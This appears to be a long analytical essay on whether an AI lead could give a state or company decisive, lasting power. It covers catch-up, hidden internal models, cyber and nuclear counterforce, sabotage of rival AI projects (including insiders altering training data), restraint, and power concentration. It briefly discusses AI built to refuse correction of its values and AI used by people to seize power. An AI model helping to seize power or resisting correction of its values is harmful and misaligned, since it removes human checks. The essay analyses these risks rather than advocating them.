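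The top of the range is also partly guesswork. It starts from estimates of how much automated research would speed up software progress, then assumes that half of this progress matters to the wider economy and that the leader keeps a quarter of its speed-up after others copy it. If the leader kept less, fewer runs would reach the threshold.

There is some evidence for the hardware moat. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold when he wrote in 2026. Companies with more revenue can buy more compute. But a lead in revenue hasn't so far stopped a follower from growing faster. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year, while Anthropic's, which started smaller, was growing tenfold.

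### When a follower can still respond

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. One strategy, full-stack denial, combines controls on advanced chips with measures that make it harder for the leader to turn income into hardware. Another, ecosystem containment, uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

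Without an intelligence explosion, the strongest version of denial kept the leader below the 100-fold threshold for 20 years in 93% of runs, and the weakest did so in 30%. With an explosion, even the strongest version succeeded in only 12%. The strongest version of containment succeeded in 19% of runs without an explosion and under 1% of runs with one. In some of the successful runs, the leader may have reached the threshold after the 20 years.

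Sytsma concludes from these simulations that early, weak action works better than late, strong action, because feedback has had less time to build up. The evidence is best for runs with an intelligence explosion, where strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower acted early, but its success rate fell quickly with delay. The conclusion is less convincing for slower accumulation, because strong denial still worked in 93% of those runs after the gap had reached fivefold, so weak early action could do little better.

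The strategy might also be hard to use. It requires the poorer bloc to cut off the richer one from chips or other supplies, whereas today the United States, which leads in AI, restricts sales to China. A follower could cut off the leader only if it controlled something the leader needed and couldn't quickly replace.

The model has other important limits. It leaves out misalignment, misuse, loss of control, allies and third countries. It assumes that AI can do any work people can, though Sytsma finds that relaxing this assumption doesn't necessarily prevent a decisive economic advantage. It also keeps the strength of each feedback constant. If followers caught up faster as the gap widened, the gap could become very large but stop short of growing forever. The model measures income, which is only one source of power.

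### How followers catch up

Britain's early lead in industrial machinery and America's in semiconductors both shrank as other countries copied the technology. Sytsma notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to repeat the pattern in January 2025, when its R1 model appeared to match the best American models' test results at a fraction of the cost and despite export controls. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. By August 2026, they judged GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue.

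Followers have several ways to catch up. The simplest is imitation, since a company that knows an approach works can avoid many of the leader's failed experiments. Employees who change jobs take that knowledge with them. Distillation transfers some of a rival's capability without revealing how the rival achieved it. If the leader releases its model's weights, a competitor can start from the finished model.

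A rival that stole the weights of the leader's best model would immediately have an equally good model, but it would still need chips to run it. With a tenth of the leader's compute, it could run only a tenth as many copies, so its automated research would probably progress more slowly and a gap would open again.

A shortage of compute can also help a follower by slowing the leader. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a million extra AI researchers will mostly wait for chips, and *p* will be lower. But if the leader can outbid everyone else for scarce chips, the shortage becomes part of Sytsma's hardware moat.

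Several of these routes could close as AI takes over research. A company that uses its best model only internally gives competitors no outputs to distil. If a few executives and many AI systems do the research, fewer employees can take its methods elsewhere. Anthropic has already explained its redactions to METR partly as a way to avoid helping other developers. Followers that have kept up by copying might therefore fall behind just as each month of lead becomes more valuable. Theft would still be possible and more tempting, so the leader's computer security would matter more.

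### How far behind the followers are

The best-measured gap is between closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models took to match the scores of earlier closed ones. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, these lags correspond to differences in task length of about 1.8 and 3.1 times.

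Epoch AI found a longer lag for cyber capabilities in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). At the same doubling time, this lag would be a factor of 3.2 to 3.8. A follower can be close behind on general tests but much further behind in an area that matters for security.

In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put open models' general lag behind closed models at about 4.4 months, which meant closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long. It also estimated that open models' task length was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends had continued, open models would have caught up in about 11 months. But Kinniment and colleagues' 3.6-month doubling time for the leading public models is slightly shorter than Mozilla's figure for open ones. If that is right, open models are no longer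 gaining. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 4.4-month lag makes the ratio of task lengths 2.3 instead of 1.74, even though the lag in months is the same.

The size of a measured lead also depends on the test. Cloutier and colleagues warn against using one set of benchmarks to compare models from different years, because each benchmark suits models from a particular period. Once the best models get nearly everything right on an old test, trailing models can match their scores without matching their abilities. A test that is too hard for most models can exaggerate the gap, since a small real advantage may decide whether a model gets any answers right.

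These figures suggest that followers have kept up reasonably well when the gap is measured in months. They don't show whether followers could still keep up if research became largely automated, because nobody has observed that yet.

### What the companies hold back

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, while the leading companies have stronger ones in-house. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including internal models strengthens the case for a lasting speed-up. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump in progress, with Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that reading is hard to maintain once internal models are included. Adding the latest ones raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Mowshowitz also quotes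 the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies can use vastly more compute to run their models than outsiders can, so a company could have a large advantage even over a customer using the same model.

Secrecy can make the public lead smaller or larger than the real one. The real lead equals the public lead plus the time the leader holds its models back, minus the time the follower does. Suppose a follower appears to be three months behind, the leader waits three months before releasing a model, and the follower waits one. The real lead is then five months. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, the leader is about 2.6 times as capable, rather than the 1.8 times estimated from public tests. The public lead is accurate if both wait equally long and too large if the follower waits longer.

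OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may all be holding models back, so public rankings are a poor guide to which of them is ahead. Public comparisons between these companies and open-weight developers are more likely to understate the gap, since open-weight developers have less reason to delay a model they intend to give away. But a Chinese company could also keep its best model to itself, and there is no Chinese equivalent of METR's investigation at Anthropic to show whether any has.

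Outsiders may also learn about an internal advance only months later. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of tasks AI can complete would have roughly doubled between July and the review.

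A company that stopped releasing its best models would hide its lead and prevent rivals from distilling them. Public benchmarks could then keep showing a gap of three or four months while the real gap grew. To detect this, inspectors would need to know what the company's internal models can do, how long it has had them, and how much of its compute it uses for research.

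## Whether a lead in AI can become lasting control over others

Much better AI gives its owner control over other people only if the owner can turn it into something they can't resist or do without, such as weapons, wealth or command of a scarce resource. Most of these take time to build. If building them takes longer than the lead lasts, followers will have equally good AI before the leader can dominate them. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, a think-tank report, accordingly looks at how Washington or Beijing might lose power as well as gain it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

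### What the others could lose

A country that falls far behind might lose the ability to compete. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries began to grow much faster than everyone else. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal sees a similar danger for middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI cluster performance and China had 15%. Segal thinks the middle powers will never catch up if frontier AI still needs enormous amounts of energy, chips and capital, and also starts to improve itself.

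A country that falls far behind economically may still be able to defend itself. North Korea can't compete with the United States economically, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

A country might also lose the ability to reverse the outcome later. In the nineteenth century, China could neither match British industry nor keep out British gunboats. It eventually recovered both abilities because Britain could not stop it from learning to build factories, warships and nuclear weapons. A leader that wanted lasting control would have to prevent such a recovery. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) therefore defines decisive strategic advantage more strictly than Bostrom does, requiring that the holder also be able to keep its position indefinitely.

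### Cyber operations

A cyberattack needs no factories, so it is probably the quickest way to exploit a lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine an AI-enabled cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. They call this "subnuclear dominance" because the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Preparing a large cyberattack takes longer than carrying it out, because the attacker has to get into thousands of systems, some of them not connected to the internet, and stay hidden until it wants them all to fail. It can't rehearse on the real targets without risking discovery, and it loses access once its rival repairs the flaws it used. Meanwhile the rival can patch its software, keep offline backups and disconnect its most important systems. A successful attack could kill many people and wipe out months of a country's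 output, but the country could rebuild unless the attacker followed up with something else.

A leader might gain a more lasting advantage by attacking other AI projects. If a follower is three months behind, the leader could corrupt its training runs and stretch the gap to a year. Repeated attacks could leave the follower unable to compete, but the leader would have to keep breaking into its systems, and a nuclear-armed victim might retaliate.

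### Defeating a nuclear deterrent

A state with nuclear weapons can deter an attack as long as enough of them would survive it. Hendrycks and colleagues list ways AI might undermine this, including sensors that reveal submarines, systems that locate mobile launchers, and missile defences that stop any surviving missiles. In the blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale thinks an attacker would have the best chance with a surprise strike in peacetime, when most missiles, bombers and launchers would be in known places and only a few submarines would be hidden at sea.

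The attacker would also need to intercept any missiles it failed to destroy. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each warhead, it could engage 11 warheads, with a 37% chance that at least one got through (1 − (1 − 0.45⁴)¹¹). A single submarine can carry more than 11 warheads. To have a 99% chance of stopping all 100 warheads in a larger attack, the United States would have to fire 12 interceptors at each, or 1,200 in total. Even that assumes that the interceptors fail independently and that no decoys fool them. Pimpale imagines thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit, which he thinks AI could make affordable.

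Building and launching all this would be the slowest step. Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years after gaining a large enough lead in AI, but he puts the current American lead over China at seven months. With that lead, China would match the AI America had at the start of the project within seven months, leaving at least 17 months before the system was ready. It could use the time to send more submarines to sea, disperse its launchers, dig tunnels, make decoys and build more warheads. Pimpale replies that an attacker with better AI could adapt faster than the defender. That is plausible if the attacker keeps its lead, but it would still have to risk its cities by relying on a system it had never tried against a real retaliation.

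The defender's procurement could also be slow. In a paper on international security, OpenAI considers a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times as fast by 2030. Before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, sensing technology would be 50 years beyond what planners had expected at the end of the submarine's service life.

The experts in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) disagree about whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors access to destructive weapons. In the second case, AI might make weak countries harder to dominate but everyone less safe. Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, because the leading country would have to succeed in several demanding technical areas at once to make retaliation tolerable.

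### New weapons and industrial growth

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner argued that a leader wouldn't need godlike technology to win. He imagined robot factories producing millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones, and thought the leader's economy would dwarf those of its rivals within a decade at most.

Faster research speeds up only part of that process. If AI could do a fraction *p* of a project's work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would go at most 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. For example, if AI could instantly do the design work in a ten-year weapons programme with eight years of design and two of testing and construction, the programme would still take two years. Pimpale cites this rule, known as Amdahl's law, as a reason why even infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for experiments.

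Robots could speed up construction too. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that this kind of growth will start later and be slower than an intelligence explosion. AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years. Robots also take longer to build more robots than AI takes to improve AI.

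In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss three phases of industrial growth. AI would first direct human workers, then robots would reproduce themselves, and eventually machines would build things atom by atom. The first phase favours a country with many factories and skilled workers. China has more of both than the United States, so it might win the industrial race even if the United States reaches AGI first.

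Growth could also take away other countries' ability to compete if bigger economies grew faster. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) models this by making an economy's growth rate proportional to its output *Y*:

d*Y*/d*t* = *kY*², so *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*).

Suppose a trading bloc with 60% of world output stops trading with everyone else. By the time its share reaches 99%, its economy has grown nearly 200-fold, while the rest of the world's has only tripled. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes a year, the whole process takes about two. But the seventh doubling would take less than a week. According to the post, doubling times of weeks are plausible at the limits of technology, so growth in this example is probably too fast near the end. The post also says that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth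 much.

A single country would have trouble reaching half of world output. The United States produces about a quarter, and the post suggests that it might reach 70% if AI did for it what the Industrial Revolution did for Britain. But it would have to replace imports such as the chip-making machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Suddenly cutting off trade might temporarily reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level. Meanwhile, the excluded countries could trade with each other and copy the leader's technology.

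The post predicts a lot of copying. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers and factories, most of which are in other countries. German workers might, for instance, use American AI to learn how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would build the next generation of robots there. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid some of American companies' most profitable sales.

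A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that leaks, spying and imitation happen at human speed. If the leader is progressing 100 times as fast as normal, an idea that takes a year to reach a rival arrives the equivalent of a century out of date. This is a good argument if the leader keeps its AI to itself. But if it sells AI services abroad, the AI can teach foreign factories as fast as it works. RAND's simulation also depends heavily on how fast technology spreads, which is uncertain.

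### Scarce resources and space launch

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled access to space could eventually have far more resources than everyone on the ground. The Washington Examiner's *SpaceX has a monopoly* (2026) reports that SpaceX has launched more than 80% of the mass sent to orbit worldwide each year since 2023. Its new Starship rocket could give the United States about 99% of launch capacity, according to Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026).

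Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, estimate that a leader who occupied the best orbits and sites on the Moon would add perhaps only 5–7% to the cost of a rival's trillion-dollar space programme. A more aggressive leader could put interceptors in orbit to destroy rockets as they took off. That would cost about $150–390 billion to set up, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years. The United States could afford it, and its planned Golden Dome missile defence would have similar capabilities.

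The slowest step would be building an industry in space large enough to outgrow the Earth's. The leader would have to keep that industry supplied and its interceptors effective throughout. Rivals could jam or hack the satellites, attack them with lasers, or launch many rockets at once to overwhelm them. They could also build more launch sites than the cost estimate assumes, since it counts only today's sites. They could also threaten war on Earth, and might do so even if they had no interest in space, because interceptors that can shoot down any rocket could also stop their nuclear missiles.

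Stone and colleagues give a 5% chance that a lead in space would enable a decisive strategic advantage. They give an 85% chance that the first mover would gain a big lead that a well-resourced rival could still overcome, and a 10% chance that space would just reflect the balance of power on Earth. These figures are judgements about technology that nobody has built. But if the leader did lock others out of space, this would be unusually hard to reverse, because the leader's resources would keep growing while the others stayed confined to one planet. Parrack expects the United States to develop this capability but not to use it.

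### Whether slow adoption blunts a lead

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best general reason to doubt all these routes. They argue that AI will take decades to change the world because, after a method is invented, somebody has to turn it into a useful product, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. The full benefits of electricity likewise took decades to arrive, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and production methods around electric motors.

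AI adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. An AI can't learn everything it needs from a computer. It also needs experience with real patients, machines or soldiers, which it can gain only as fast as people allow.

If they are right, a lead of six months or even two years is worth little. By the time the leader's army and industry had learned to use its AI, everyone else would have equally good AI. The winner would be whoever adopted AI best rather than whoever invented it, which Segal says is what the middle powers hope for. *National Power After AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly compares a major technology to a change in the environment, which helps or harms countries depending on the institutions and resources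 they already have.

One reply is that AI research doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI. Binder reports that researchers at frontier companies have largely stopped writing their own code. An AI company can change its own working methods without persuading hospitals or regulators, so its lead might grow very large before adoption elsewhere has gone far. The company would still have to turn that lead into power in the physical world, where Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger.

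Another reply is that some of the delays are choices. A democracy in peacetime tests medicines and vehicles carefully because it cares about accidents. A dictator, a group planning a coup or a government that fears imminent defeat might accept many more failures. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so what they found in hospitals is weak evidence of how quickly an army would deploy drones in a war. Enough AI workers might also redesign organisations, or start new ones with no old habits to change.

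These replies make slow adoption less certain, but it could still protect the leader's rivals. The leader has to finish before they catch up, so even one slow, unavoidable step, such as launching 100,000 interceptors, can give them enough time. This protection is much weaker if the leader is years ahead or can stop its rivals from using the time.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals could also use that time to attack the leader's AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes nuclear mutual assured destruction. In this standoff, a state doesn't try to gain a monopoly on power through AI because it knows its rivals would disable its project before it succeeded.

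A rival could begin with espionage and then secretly sabotage the leader's AI project, for instance by having an insider alter the training data. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply over the internet. The next steps would be missile strikes and finally threats against other targets. The leader couldn't easily protect itself, since a buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would have a motive to stop the project whether or not the leader solved alignment, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten them as much as a controlled one.

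Detection is a serious difficulty for sabotage, which has to come before the leader gains its advantage. Nobody knows what the last safe moment looks like, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see. Suppose a country watches 100 foreign data centres, one of which is being used in a bid for dominance. If its spies recognise the real one 90% of the time and wrongly suspect 5% of the others, they will suspect about six, each with only about a 15% chance of being the right one. The country must either attack facilities that are probably harmless or risk waiting too long.

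Inspections could help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might check a project without revealing its secrets. But a lead in AI would probably help the leader hide its work and defend its computers. The threat of sabotage might therefore fail when rivals need it most, against a country that is far ahead, even if it deters one that is only slightly ahead.

Secrecy also conflicts with deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues favour covert cyberattacks because training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so a victim might not notice the interference. But a leader who blames a software bug will try again. To be deterred, the leader has to know that its rivals can and will attack, and an attack it can trace to them might start a larger conflict.

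Hendrycks and colleagues want states to limit that risk by agreeing in advance on which acts would provoke which responses, and by building data centres far from cities. These steps would reduce misunderstandings and casualties, but a missile strike on American or Chinese soil would still be an act of war between nuclear powers, so the threat might not be credible. Patell and Guest find that experts differ widely on how likely preventive attacks are, and place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. Katzke and Futerman see the same danger as a reason not to race.

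Even if the standoff worked, it would mainly protect states strong enough to carry out sabotage. It would do little for a small country, or for Americans who feared what their own government might do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a way to gain time for verification, and don't want it to last for decades.

### Why a leader might want to reassure its rivals

A leader could reduce the temptation to attack by convincing its rivals that they would survive its victory. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint. They propose it for the sake of the United States rather than China, because a preventive war would be terrible for the United States even if it won. Giving up the option of destroying its rivals might therefore be worthwhile. The United States made similar choices at times during the Cold War, when it designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for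 the ability to win.

Partial reassurance can be enough to keep a rival from starting a war. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 30% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 40% chance that it would then use that advantage to destroy their state. The overall risk of destruction is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%. If American restraint halves the last probability, the risk falls to 3%, which might be low enough for them to prefer waiting to war. If they also expect to catch up eventually, the reassurance has to last only until then.

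It is hard for a country to make a believable promise to behave well after gaining a decisive advantage, because the advantage would change the country. The United States might behave well now because other countries can punish it, and stop when they no longer can. Its leaders and their aims may also change. Patell and Guest therefore look for ways to make a country worse off if it breaks the promise.

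Spending money is not enough to show that a government has good intentions. Let *G* be what an aggressive government would gain by crushing its rivals, and *S* the amount it has already spent on reassuring them. It ends up with *G* − *S* if it attacks and −*S* if it doesn't. *S* is the same either way, so it attacks whenever *G* is positive. Such a government would gladly pay *S* to avoid a preventive war until it was ready to attack.

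The United States would damage its reputation only by breaking the promise, so concern for its reputation can affect its choice. But voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary, and a country that dominated the world would have less need for a good reputation abroad. Patell and Guest also consider escrow, in which the United States would hand over assets and get them back only if it kept its word. If the assets are worth *E*, the United States would gain from attacking only when *G* is greater than *E*. But it is hard to think of assets worth more than control of the world, or of anyone who could keep them safe from the country that controlled it.

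A more ambitious approach is to make the attack impossible. The United States could have AI companies add respect for other countries' sovereignty to the documents that describe how their AI should behave. An AI trained on such a document might refuse to help conquer a foreign country, just as Claude is supposed to refuse to help with a coup. Special hardware might also prevent AI from having certain dangerous abilities, but its proponents think developing it could take several years.

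Other countries would have to verify that the AI would refuse, that nobody had removed the refusal, and that there was no secret AI without it. Ordinary scientific research by a well-behaved AI might still lead to weapons. The AI would also have to refuse to build a successor that lacked the same principles. That would make its values very difficult to correct if the developers had got them wrong, so a strong guarantee to foreign rivals could increase the risk of losing control of the AI.

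Patell and Guest think that no single measure would be enough to make a leader's promises credible, but several together might be. This seems more likely to work early, while the outcome is uncertain and rivals can still punish a broken promise. A leader close to a decisive advantage would have much more trouble convincing anyone.

### Companies against governments

Companies rather than governments are building the most capable AI. Segal reports that US private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-military AI research in fiscal year 2025. AI companies also understand their systems better than regulators do. Segal thinks these companies could already cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or regulation. He also thinks that if they built superintelligence, they could use cyberattacks,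 political influence or new weapons to seize power.

A company's home government is a much harder opponent. It can arrest the company's executives, cut off its electricity, stop its exports or take government business elsewhere. Binder mentions that days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government temporarily put export controls on the model because of its hacking abilities.

The longest test of this leverage so far is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which Segal describes as an apparent attempt to punish it and intimidate others. The military was using Claude to support operations in Iran at the time.

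Anthropic challenged the government in court. The government argued that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Judges have disagreed about whether the government's treatment of Anthropic was lawful.

The dispute is good evidence that a government can punish a leading developer that openly refuses its terms, but weaker evidence about a company that wants power. Anthropic went to court instead of hiding its capabilities or threatening to shut down systems the government relied on. The government could also turn to other American companies with similar AI. If one company were far ahead, the government would lose much more by punishing it, and might not learn how far ahead the company was until it was too late.

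Foreign governments may not care who wins such disputes. Patell and Guest note that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. If the Chinese government saw superintelligence the same way, it might want to sabotage a private project as much as a public one.

Who wins matters a great deal to Americans. A company that could ignore the Pentagon would be dangerously free of outside control. But if the Pentagon can make every developer drop its objections to domestic surveillance, the state's use of AI loses an outside check.

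## Whether concentrated power can be avoided

When a government and an AI company fight over who controls the technology, one of them gains power, and the public may not benefit either way. Some writers conclude that AI will concentrate power whatever anyone does. The essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that even an aligned artificial superintelligence (ASI) would probably lead to a global dictatorship, whether a democracy or a totalitarian state built it. In its example, the head of a Pentagon research programme uses a superintelligence to seize power. The president can't send the army to stop him because the superintelligence can defeat it, and Congress has even fewer ways to stop him.

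The essay describes two possible ways to avoid concentrated power. One is a superintelligence that protects democracy and refuses orders to abolish it. Nobody could be allowed to change this commitment, so a mistake in the superintelligence's design would be permanent. The other is slow progress with widely distributed AI, so that no new generation of AI can overpower all the copies of the previous one.

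A commenter replied that Oppenheimer didn't use the atomic bomb to take over, but that is a poor comparison because he would have needed an air force. Another commenter expects many superintelligences rather than one. This is a better objection because the argument needs one holder to outmatch everyone else. If the leader owns a share *s* of the world's AI chips and its AI does *g* times as much work per chip as anyone else's, it can do more work than everyone else combined when *gs* > 1 − *s*. With 20% of the chips, its AI has to be more than four times as productive, while with half the chips, any edge is enough. Doing more work than the rest of the world isn't the same as defeating it, but the edge a leader needs depends heavily on its share of the chips.

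### Chips, capital and the number of companies

In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his guest Dylan Patel predict that Anthropic and OpenAI will soon control most of the world's usable computing power. The two companies earn more from each chip than others do, so they can outbid everyone. Training also has economies of scale, chips are scarce, and AI that improves itself would add to the leaders' advantage. The two men could not settle whether anything might counter these forces.

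If the two companies each had 30% of the chips, either would need AI 2.3 times as productive as everyone else's to outmatch the rest of the world, including the other company. If AI productivity doubled every 3.6 months, as the length of tasks AI can complete does, a lead of four to five months would be enough. But governments could still seize either company's data centres.

The prediction about chips could also be wrong. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, argues that the market's structure depends on how much capital a company needs to enter it and whether models become interchangeable. If models are cheap to build and interchangeable, the market will resemble the one for generic medicines. If they are expensive and interchangeable, it will resemble the market for crude oil, which only giant companies can afford to drill for. If they are cheap but distinctive, many companies will each have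 a specialism. A few technology giants will have a lasting hold on the frontier only if models are both expensive and distinctive. Gahntz doesn't say how likely each outcome is, but open-weight models are close enough behind the frontier that the outcomes with cheap models remain possible.

A financial crash might not spread power either. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that unless regulators act first, the dominant companies could absorb their failing rivals, as happened with the railroads.

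In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) compare predictions of permanent concentration with Marx's. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. An owner who hoards a resource gives everyone else a reason to invent a substitute, and a democracy can break up a company that becomes too powerful. These are good reasons to doubt that whoever leads first in AI will lead forever, but they are weaker if the leader's AI also does most of the inventing, or if the company becomes too strong for the government to break up.

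### The case for someone who can stop everyone

A different argument is that concentrated power is necessary. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If anyone could have built a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, banning physics research would only have delayed the destruction of cities.

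The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have many different motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

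Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and could not be deterred. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people. If each could destroy a city, at least eight cities would be lost even if police stopped 99.9% of them. He therefore imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a camera and microphone, and AI alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. Every country would need something like it, because a pandemic that killed billions could start in any country that refused. On this argument, a single superpower would be enough if it could impose the system on everyone else.

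AI makes the argument more pressing. A model that can design weapons is much easier to copy than a uranium plant, and as training gets cheaper, an enforcer would have to watch more people.

*On the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If the proportion were one in a billion rather than the estimated one in a million, there would be eight such people instead of 8,000, and ordinary police work might be enough. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

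Even if Bostrom is right, his argument supports only giving an enforcer the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes and to prevent disasters between states. A government could start by letting a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it.

Several parties could also share the power. Bostrom suggests a surveillance system that works only when several independent parties give permission. Suppose a single official has a 10% chance of abusing the system and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing to use it. If there are five such officials and any three can authorise its use, both chances fall to about 0.9%. But that assumes they make their mistakes independently, which they might not if they all relied on the same AI adviser.

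Elections or courts might remove an enforcer who abused their power. This safeguard is the hardest to guarantee because, as Hadshar points out, people in authority may remove limits on their power that become inconvenient. Bostrom acknowledges that even an unused surveillance system could make tyranny more likely, but replies that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a crisis.

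### What history predicts

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that life from Earth will eventually form a world order with a single agency at the top. It rests partly on a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now international organisations. Better surveillance might continue this trend, while better cryptography might hinder it.

The trend has often reversed at the largest scale. The British and Soviet empires broke up, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193, mostly because empires dissolved. The hypothesis has no deadline and allows for a democratic world republic, so someone can accept it and still try to stop one country or company from ruling everyone else.

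In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) thinks dictatorship will more likely than not become the usual form of government again. Nearly all states were dictatorships for about 5,000 years, and democracy has been common for only about two centuries, which is about as long as it lasted in ancient Greece.

His explanation draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that elites resist democracy less when voters' demands threaten less of their wealth and when denying people the vote is more dangerous. Landowners had a lot to lose, because voters could divide up their estates and keep farming. A factory is harder to divide, and its owner benefits from schools that educate the workers. Crowded cities and mass armies also made it more dangerous to deny people the vote.

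Automation could reverse these changes. Owners would no longer need educated workers, and people living on welfare would have more reason to demand the owners' wealth. Striking and refusing conscription would lose their force.

This economic reasoning is more persuasive than the historical pattern. Garfinkel mentions trends that reversed and others that lasted, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, but he doesn't count how often each happens. He also admits that theories of democratisation are hard to confirm and that this one neglects culture. The end of democracy would be grim, but it wouldn't by itself give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because power could still be divided among many separate dictatorships.

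### What the old checks depended on

Monopolies and empires have lost their power before, but some of the forces that brought them down depended on human labour. AI would therefore affect these checks very differently:

| Check on power | Why it worked | If AI does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking up monopolies | The state was stronger than the company | Works while the state remains stronger |
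| Revolts against empires | Empires needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to hold territory | Much weaker |
| Strikes and draft resistance | Rulers needed workers and soldiers | Fails |
| Elections | Officials and soldiers obeyed the result | Depends on whom the AI obeys |
| Rival states | Each had its own armed forces | Works if rivals have similar AI |

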